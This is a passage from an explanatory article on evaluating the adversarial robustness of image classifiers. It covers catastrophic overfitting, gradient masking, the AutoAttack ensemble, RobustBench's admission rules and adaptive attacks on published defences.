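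FGSM training took about 12 minutes and PGD training about 69. In the two runs that ended at 0.00%, the network was reasonably robust at first, then lost all robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting and suspected that it happened because the training examples were too uniform. FGSM from the original picture moves nearly every value by the full budget, and a step of 16/255 carries almost any starting point to the edge of the permitted region, so the network rarely trains on anything in between. Consistent with this, the changes that PGD found on a collapsed network lay mostly between the original picture and the edge.

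The collapse raises accuracy under FGSM but cuts it to almost zero under PGD. In Pan's run, accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had ended up in the same state.

Pan also saved the weights at short intervals and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. There was some warning, because the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. (A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated ones.) *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes another symptom: the average losses on FGSM and PGD examples are similar early in training, but a large gap opens once masking sets in. Wong and colleagues used a simpler check of their own, running five-step PGD on one batch of training pictures at the end of each epoch and stopping if accuracy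 suddenly dropped.

Researchers proposed many other remedies after the random start. N-FGSM uses stronger random noise, GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, and ELLE penalises departures from a locally linear loss. *SORA* (2026) describes a method from 2025 that chooses a separate step size for each picture, based on how closely the starting noise matches the gradient direction. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained networks with more than 20 methods under the same conditions, three times per method. The best one-step methods nearly matched PGD training. On CIFAR-10, NuAT reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and LIET, from 2025, reached 49.99%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, which took more than twice as long. But a remedy that works on one dataset may not work as well on another. On CIFAR-100, LIET reached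 26.64% and NuAT only 14.41%.

Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% on this benchmark rather than zero, presumably because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which came before the collapse. The score applies only to that checkpoint, and a developer who kept the last one could have a network with no robustness.

ELLE's accuracy over three runs averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of 8.82 and 25.27 points. If two of the runs were alike, the third would have kept about 37% accuracy under PGD and about 3% under AutoAttack. PGD would then have missed most of the weakness in that run.

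Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a trigger hidden in its inputs. Pan attributes it to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD.

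Pan's remedy is therefore to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best value. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. But four runs are weak evidence, and Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also cannot prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift too. Nor does monitoring PGD accuracy catch every collapse. In one run without the safeguard, the network lost its robustness on test pictures while its validation accuracy under PGD stayed high.

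### Logits too large for the attack

A network can also mask its gradients simply by having very large logits. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the network gives class $i$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x Z_i - \nabla_x Z_y\big).$$

When the correct class has a probability near 1, the other classes have probabilities near 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. This is called saturation. A tiny gradient alone does little harm to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The attack fails when those entries become too small for the computer to store.

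If there are two classes and the true class's logit is 10 higher than the other's, the other class's probability is about 0.00005. If the logit is 110 higher, that probability is about $2 \times 10^{-48}$, which is smaller than any positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The computer stores it as zero, which makes the gradient zero, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the pixels unchanged.

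Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone made PGD effective and its estimate of robustness much more accurate.

Dividing the logits by a positive constant does not change which one is highest, so the network's decisions and therefore its true robustness were the same in all four tests. In the example above, dividing by 10 reduces the lead from 110 to 11 and raises the other class's probability to about 0.00002, which the computer can store easily.

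An evaluator can detect saturation by counting the zeros in the gradient. Rescaling the logits fixes it, as does using a loss that does not depend on their scale, such as the one Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported a large advance on ImageNet. Their method adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss $J$ whenever a clean picture $x_i$ and its adversarial version $\tilde x_i$ produce different logits:

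$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(Z(x_i),\, Z(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

$D$ measures the difference, $m$ is the number of pictures in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. All their attacks were targeted, and none took more than ten steps.

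Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

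Plots of the loss around individual pictures were sometimes bumpier for a network trained with logit pairing than for an undefended one. Logit pairing made attacks take more steps but did not prevent them from succeeding.

Engstrom and colleagues did not test the exact networks behind the 27.9% figure. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told them that the figure came from other, unreleased models. The released network was also trained differently, on clean pictures rather than the mixture of clean and adversarial pictures that the original paper mainly recommended.

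In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of logit pairing on three datasets. They also tested logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits and needs no adversarial examples. The next table gives accuracy under three versions of PGD. The strong version takes more and larger steps, and the last column shows results when the attack also uses 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

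| Dataset and training | Default PGD | Strong PGD, one run | Strong PGD, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the logit-pairing network appears more robust than the adversarially trained one under the default attack, but much less robust under the strongest attack. Masking can therefore inflate a single defence's score and also change which of two defences looks better.

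Logit pairing may still add a little robustness to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% when half of the training images were adversarial, but lowered it from 6.7% to 6.4% when all of them were. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gain was real or came from a loss surface that was still hard for attacks to search.

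### Checking for masking

Carlini and colleagues recommend checks for finding such failures. Most compare an attack with one that should do more damage. If the stronger attack does less damage, it is not working properly.

An attack's success rate should eventually level off as the number of steps grows, so the evaluator doubles the number of steps and confirms that the rate stays the same. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and steps of one intensity level, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. This check would have exposed the weakness of the released logit-pairing network. It would not help with the single-pixel example, where PGD moves back and forth forever, so the evaluator should also vary the step size and the starting point. An iterative attack should also succeed more often than a one-step attack, and a higher success rate for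 the one-step attack suggests that the iterative attack has got stuck.

A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, since every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. FGSM breaks this rule in the single-pixel example, where it reaches a loss of 0.30 with a budget of one level and only 0.05 with eight. Carlini and colleagues also suggest raising the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same solid grey, so no network can do better than guess, and if one appears to, the attack is faulty.

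Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs to estimate how to change an image. They have less information than a white-box attack, so they should do worse, both overall and on nearly every image. But on the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a gradient-free attack called SPSA reduced accuracy to 54.1%, while default PGD, a white-box attack, reduced it only to 70.6%. This was a clear warning that PGD was overestimating the network's robustness. The best attack reduced accuracy to 5.0%, so SPSA also greatly underestimated the weakness.

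The same comparison also flagged the adversarially trained MNIST network, which kept 92.9% accuracy under SPSA and 95.2% under default PGD. The default attack was only somewhat weak in this case, and the network kept 88.0% under the strongest attack. A failed check therefore shows that the attack needs improvement, but not that the network's robustness is entirely false.

Some defences hide the probabilities that SPSA needs, for example by rounding them. Attacks that use only the predicted label still work, although they need many more queries.

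Transfer attacks compute their gradients on another network, so gradient masking does not affect them. They too should do less damage than a direct attack, but they did not on the one-step-trained Inception v3.

Random noise uses no information about the network. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about 100 pictures. If a random change within the budget causes an error on a picture where the gradient attack found none, the gradients must have led the attack away from that error. Finding no errors this way is only weak evidence that none exist, because random search is very inefficient in thousands of dimensions.

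Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item. Athalye and colleagues said much the same of their own list of five warning signs:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time.
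4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not increase success.

Later papers nevertheless often treated the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defence did not depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which showed none of the five signs. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training.

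Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, and attacked both versions with ten-step PGD. They then repeated the attack on the noisy network, averaging each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise.

| Budget | Without noise | With noise | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

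Under the usual attack, the noise seems to add about five points at the smaller budget and ten at the larger. When the attack averages gradients, the noisy network is less robust than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred for the other four ways of adding noise to the ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer.

The five signs probably failed to reveal this because the noise weakened the gradients without making them useless. PGD still did more damage than cruder attacks, and more at larger budgets, so every comparison came out as expected even though PGD was performing well below its best. Noise also disrupts the gradient-free attacks that should expose masking. Carlini and colleagues had noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat these attacks.

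Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack that uses averaged gradients, but accept that the checks may still miss some cases of masking.

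## How does the standard set of attacks work, and what has it found?

Several of the failures in the previous section happened because the evaluator used too few steps, a step size that made PGD move back and forth, or a loss whose gradient vanished. For AutoAttack, Croce and Hein combined four attacks that tend to fail on different networks and chose all the settings in advance, so two people who test the same network should get almost the same result.

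| Attack | What it searches for | Uses gradients | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Any wrong label, using the cross-entropy loss | Yes | 100 steps |
| APGD-T | Each of nine wrong labels in turn, using the DLR loss | Yes | 100 steps per label |
| FAB-T | The smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | Yes | 100 steps per label |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, by random search | No | Up to 5,000 queries |

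The targeted attacks try nine wrong labels for each picture, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. On datasets with more classes, they try the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the clean picture.

### Auto-PGD

The first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. Croce and Hein saw three weaknesses in ordinary PGD: its step size is fixed, it does not account for the number of steps left, and it does not adjust when the loss stops rising. APGD starts with large steps to explore the whole permitted region, then shortens them to search around the best point found so far.

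Each update takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $z$, then mixes in some of the previous movement:

$$z = \Pi\Big(x^k + \eta \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big),$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\Big).$$

The last term is the momentum, which keeps the attack moving partly in its earlier direction. The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted region.

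The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

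The second condition detects cycles, in which a run can raise the loss on most steps, lose all the gains in one large drop, and never exceed its earlier best. Whenever the attack halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far.

Auto-PGD's large first steps are enough to solve the single-pixel example from the previous section, where PGD with steps of two levels got stuck. The first step is 16 levels, so it darkens the pixel to the edge of the region, at −8. The loss there rises as the pixel gets brighter, so the second step's provisional point is +8, but the momentum term pulls the pixel back to +2. The loss also rises with brightness at +2, so the third step reaches +8, where the network misclassifies the picture.

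Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using three step sizes for PGD, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks. But average accuracy fell only slightly, from 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version to 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing Auto-PGD's loss function lowered the average much further, to 48.53%.

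### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - Z_r}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The numerator is the true class's lead over $r$. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the picture correctly, and is positive only when the network misclassifies it.

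Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the true class. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5, and adding the same number to all three doesn't change the loss either. The same multiplication would reduce the cross-entropy loss from 0.14 to about $10^{-87}$, so DLR avoids the saturation described in the previous section.

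An older loss, from Carlini and Wagner, uses only the numerator of DLR. It avoids the vanishing probabilities but still changes with the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using this loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR did on the same network, and never more than five points lower.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which aims at one wrong class $t$:

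$$\text{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Z_{(3)} + Z_{(4)})}.$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would equal the numerator whenever the true class had the largest logit and the target the third-largest. The loss would then be −1 whatever the pixels were, giving the attack no gradient to follow.

An untargeted attack pushes the input toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, even though it may never be able to reach that class. A targeted attack avoids this problem by trying the classes one at a time. On 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version did, in some cases by more than ten points, even though the untargeted version had five restarts.

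### FAB: the smallest successful change

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack. It looks for the misclassified point nearest the original input, instead of the highest loss within a limit ε on the size of the change. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the change is no larger than ε.

Like DeepFool, FAB treats the network as linear around the current point. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it estimates the distance to a class boundary in the same way as the simple method that Brooks and colleagues tested, by dividing the true class's lead by the rate at which an attacker can reduce it. If the lead is 2 and the rate is 100, the boundary is about 0.02 away, or five levels. DeepFool would step there from wherever it currently is, and can drift further from the original picture than necessary.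 FAB instead works as follows:

1. Find the nearest point on the estimated boundary to the current point, and the nearest one to the original picture, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1.
2. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly too far so as to cross the boundary.
3. If the network misclassifies the new point, save it if it is the closest error so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original picture.
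4. Repeat from the new position.

FAB follows the decision boundary while moving closer to the original input. A short search along the line between the original and the closest misclassified input it has found then reduces the change slightly more. Croce and Hein proved that rescaling or shifting the logits does not alter FAB's result.

The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation for datasets with hundreds of classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version (FAB-T), which needs only the boundary between the true class and one target class.

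### Square Attack: random search

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed an attack that needs only the network's output scores. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the whole square to either the highest or lowest permitted value. It keeps each change only if the true class's lead over its closest rival shrinks. It stops when the network makes an error or the queries run out.

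The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a CIFAR-10 picture, they start at 29 pixels wide, covering about 80% of the picture, and are four pixels wide by the 5,000th query. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to such patterns.

Masked gradients cannot make this search fail, but it is usually the weakest of the four attacks on a retrained network. On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 79.04% against an ordinary network to 16.06% against one with plain adversarial training.

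### Combining the attacks, and what they cost

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in the order of the table, each only on the pictures that all earlier attacks failed to break. This gives the same picture-by-picture count as in earlier sections and saves computation.

Most of the computation therefore goes to the pictures that survive. Each of these needs about 7,800 forward passes through the network, 5,000 of them for Square Attack, and about 1,900 backward passes to compute gradients. More robust networks take longer to test because more pictures go through all four attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network averaged 5,810 forward and 1,431 backward passes per picture. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports running times of 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one V100 graphics processor for the two networks then at the top of the CIFAR-10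 leaderboard.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they ran it with the same settings on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one its developers had obtained using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation.

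Many of the inflated figures came from variants of adversarial training. The next table shows the robust accuracy of six CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, under each attack alone and under all four together.

| Training method | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
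| Adversarial training with a new loss (Pang and colleagues) | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang) | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang) | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
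| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

All five variants beat Mądry and colleagues' network by eight to 22 points in the published figures, but do worse than it under AutoAttack.

APGD-CE, which combines a good optimiser with the usual loss, would not have exposed any of the five on its own, because its results were within about four points of each published figure. The two targeted attacks revealed most of the weakness.

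For Wang and Zhang's network, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adding targets did. Auto-PGD left 69.62% of images classified correctly with cross-entropy, 36.58% with untargeted DLR and five restarts, and 29.73% with targeted DLR. FAB-T was slightly more effective, leaving 29.10%. The combined attacks left 26.93%, about two points lower, because they fooled the network on partly different images.

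The table also shows that Square Attack did more damage than APGD-CE on four of the five variants, although it had no access to gradients. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of gradient masking, so the original developers could have used it as a warning.

Square Attack was most useful on a network that uses k-winners-take-all, a step that keeps only the largest responses in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output jumps when the set of winners changes, so gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. The published robust accuracy was 52.4%. Robust accuracy was 32.34% under APGD-T, 20.44% under Square Attack, and 18.50% under the full ensemble, while FAB-T found no adversarial examples. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks.

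Each of the four attacks did badly on at least one network. Compared with the best single attack on the same network, APGD-CE was up to 89 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB-T up to 59. APGD-T was the most reliable, always less than 12 points worse.

### RobustBench: admission rules and two accuracies

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences, but it does not accept every kind. Croce and colleagues excluded three:

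- networks whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels;
- networks with a random component, such as ME-Net and Mixup Inference;
- networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input before classifying it.

Such defences often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness, and testing each one requires an attack designed for it. Croce and colleagues accepted that the rules might bias research away from these methods, and promised to relax them if a reliable standard test appeared.

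To add a network, developers must have a public paper and share the trained weights. The RobustBench team then runs the test itself. The team may temporarily list a result without the weights, but marks it as unverified.

AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues added the warning after studying the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack lowered that accuracy by more than ten points. When they gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

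For this reason, the leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, which can be compared across rows because every network was tested with the same attacks. The other gives the lowest accuracy measured under any valid attack, which is the best estimate of the network's true robustness.

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for 8/255, the two figures differ in 16 of the 99 rows. In 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 points and comes from MultiTargeted, another attack that tries several wrong labels in turn. In the other five, it ranges from 0.37 to 11.10 points, mostly because evaluators chose attacks to suit the defence.

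The newest entries, including the leader, are from 2024. The best entry from 2021 scores 66.56%, about seven points less than the leader. The leaderboard lists the reliability warning as "unknown" for 32 entries, most of them older, including Mądry and colleagues' network.

### Which parts of the test are necessary?

Because AutoAttack takes so much computation, researchers have looked for parts they can leave out. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues added its four attacks one at a time and tested them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of their networks were adversarially trained models from RobustBench, and the fourth used k-winners-take-all. The table gives the attack success rate as a share of all images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The last column counts forward and backward passes per image for the WideResNet.

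| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 (transformer) | k-winners-take-all | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% | 196 |
| and APGD-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% | 1,440 |
| and FAB-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% | 3,290 |
| and Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% | 6,683 |

On the first three networks, FAB-T and Square Attack together broke at most one more picture in 1,000, but they accounted for more than three quarters of the passes on the WideResNet. On the fourth network, Square Attack added almost ten points. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for suspected gradient masking.

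An evaluator may not suspect gradient masking until Square Attack reveals it. Omitting Square Attack also disables AutoAttack's warning, which depends on comparing that attack's results with the others'. To guard against masking with less computation, an evaluator can run the two Auto-PGD attacks on all test images, then run Square Attack on a few hundred of those the network still classifies correctly.

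Researchers can also compare the separate attack results to check a new defence's gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square Attack was less effective against its networks than any of the three gradient-based attacks, as expected when gradients are sound.

Some recent papers run a shortened test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 percentage points higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. Its models can still be compared with each other because they were all tested the same way, but a half-point lead over a RobustBench figure would not show that a model is more robust.

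The choice of software can matter far more than the choice of components. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks, scoring each by how closely it matched the best result from all of them. Auto-PGD was among the best attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the loss function, so an evaluator should use the original code or first reproduce a known leaderboard result.

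### Constraint relaxation and other replacements

Soon after AutoAttack's release, researchers began trying to replace it with something that needs less computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) saves computation by abandoning images that seem hard to break and using the steps on the others. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to select which attacks to combine. Scionis and colleagues' 2026 ensembles extend that idea to whole robustness curves.

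The constraint-relaxation attack of Pan and colleagues reduces the computation needed much further. It lets the search temporarily leave the permitted region, because a path through larger changes may lead to an error that a confined search would miss. The attack first runs PGD and uses the resulting probabilities to pick a few likely wrong classes. It then takes up to 150 steps towards each one, in blocks of 30.

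With a budget of eight levels, the step size in the first block is four levels. For the first ten steps, the attack may change each value by up to 12 levels. The limit then returns to eight, except for one step when it shrinks to four, which pulls the search back towards the original picture. Each later block halves the step size and the limit's departures from eight, so the limits in the second block are ten, eight and six. After every step, the attack trims the changes in a copy of the picture to the true budget and tests that copy, so any error it finds is valid under the original threat model.

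Pan and colleagues tested 105 RobustBench networks. Their attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The differences in accuracy were small, with a median of 0.09 percentage points and a maximum of 0.71 among the 50 networks for which they list results. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.59% under Pan and colleagues' attack.

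These small differences are mostly not due to luck. On one WideResNet, the new attack broke every picture that AutoAttack broke, plus 18 more. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten of them and succeeded on the other eight in 5% to 47% of runs.

The relaxation accounts for the attack's extra strength. Without it, the attack left Bartoldson and colleagues' network with 73.71% accuracy, the same as AutoAttack did. Most of the saving in computation probably comes from trying fewer classes and leaving out Square Attack.

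Constraint relaxation relies entirely on gradients, and RobustBench had already excluded many of the defences on which gradients fail. The attack is a good first test for networks like those on the leaderboard and can replace AutoAttack during development. It can't replace AutoAttack for an unfamiliar defence, because it lacks the one component that would expose severe gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues promised to adopt a new standard attack if one consistently beat AutoAttack on many models with a similar amount of computation. RobustBench has not yet switched. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 paper, still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool.

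### Why AutoAttack is only a minimal test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, and said they did not consider it the ultimate attack. A network that does well has withstood only four attacks, each run for a fixed number of steps, so a different or longer attack might still succeed.

The standard settings limit how much computation each attack uses, so they can miss many adversarial examples that a longer run of the same attack would find. Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on the k-winners-take-all network with double the queries (10,000) and ten restarts, and the network's accuracy under attack fell from 20.44% to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

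Because the test is fixed and public, developers can also keep adjusting a defence until its score against AutoAttack improves, whether or not the network has become more robust. Croce and colleagues saw this risk and invited outside researchers to attack the listed networks in other ways.

Even when two standard tests agree, both can overestimate a network's accuracy under attack. On one of the MeanSparse networks, AutoAttack left accuracy at 72.08% and constraint relaxation left it at 71.85%, and the leaderboard shows no reliability warning. An attack that accounted for the operation MeanSparse adds lowered accuracy to 68.94%.

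## When must the attack be adapted to the defence?

The attack that lowered the MeanSparse network's accuracy to 68.94% was adaptive. Attackers design an adaptive attack after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works, to disprove its claimed robustness. The attack must also stay within the defence's stated threat model. If developers claim robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues consider a successful $\ell_\infty$ attack useful to know about but not a break.

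A white-box attack is adaptive only if it is designed for the defence being tested. AutoAttack at its standard settings computes gradients from the network's own weights, but Croce and Hein chose its losses and step sizes before they had seen the defence. Researchers have tuned every existing attack on existing defences, so any of these attacks may work badly on a new one. An adaptive attack does not have to use gradients.

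Rerunning an attack that broke an earlier defence is not adaptive either, unless the evaluator has first worked out what must change.

The attacker may know everything about the defence except a small secret, which must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the network. New random numbers drawn for each picture qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

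### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all papers that proposed a defence included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues checked whether these tests were good enough by designing new attacks on thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all thirteen papers had reported an adaptive attack, but the new attacks lowered the accuracy of every defence well below the published figure, in most cases to that of a baseline without the defence.

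Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the defences are not a random sample. But the team did not choose them by outcome, and it reported every defence it selected. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The table shows how many of the thirteen defences illustrated each lesson.

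| Lesson | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any processing of the input | 7 |
| Find the one or two parts that matter and target those | 6 |
| Change the attack's objective, for example by aiming at a particular class | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher loss really means a better attack | 5 |
| Try other ways of optimising the same loss | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training | 3 |

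No lesson applied to more than seven defences, so no single improved attack would have been enough.

Sometimes a defence depended on a trivial component. One defence, based on error-correcting codes, passed its outputs through the function $\log(\exp(y))$, and removing this function broke the defence. Mathematically the function returns $y$ unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable.

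### How much adaptation does a retrained network need?

Plain adversarial training changes a network's weights but adds no new operations, so the attacker can still compute exact gradients through the same layers. Attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack were built for networks of this kind. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that PGD training obscured the gradients. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of attacks on published defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) included only one or a few variants of adversarial training. They argued that dozens of others differ in ways that matter for training but not for evaluation, so an attack on one would very probably work on the rest.

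The evaluator may still need to adjust the attack. One-step training can mask gradients without adding any layers, and so can very large logits. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because the network may have overfitted to it. For a plain retrained network, AutoAttack with extra steps, restarts and a second loss will often be enough. Additional components call for more:

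| Added component | Why a standard attack fails | Usual adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, compression or another step without a useful derivative | The gradient is zero, missing or wrong | Approximate the derivative |
| Random noise or random changes to the picture | Each random draw gives a different gradient | Average over many draws |
| Purification, which tries to remove the attacker's changes by repeatedly processing the picture | The gradient vanishes or explodes over many repetitions | Approximate the process or search over different variables |
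| A detector that rejects suspicious pictures | The attack fools the classifier but not the detector | Use a loss that covers both |

### Approximating a missing derivative

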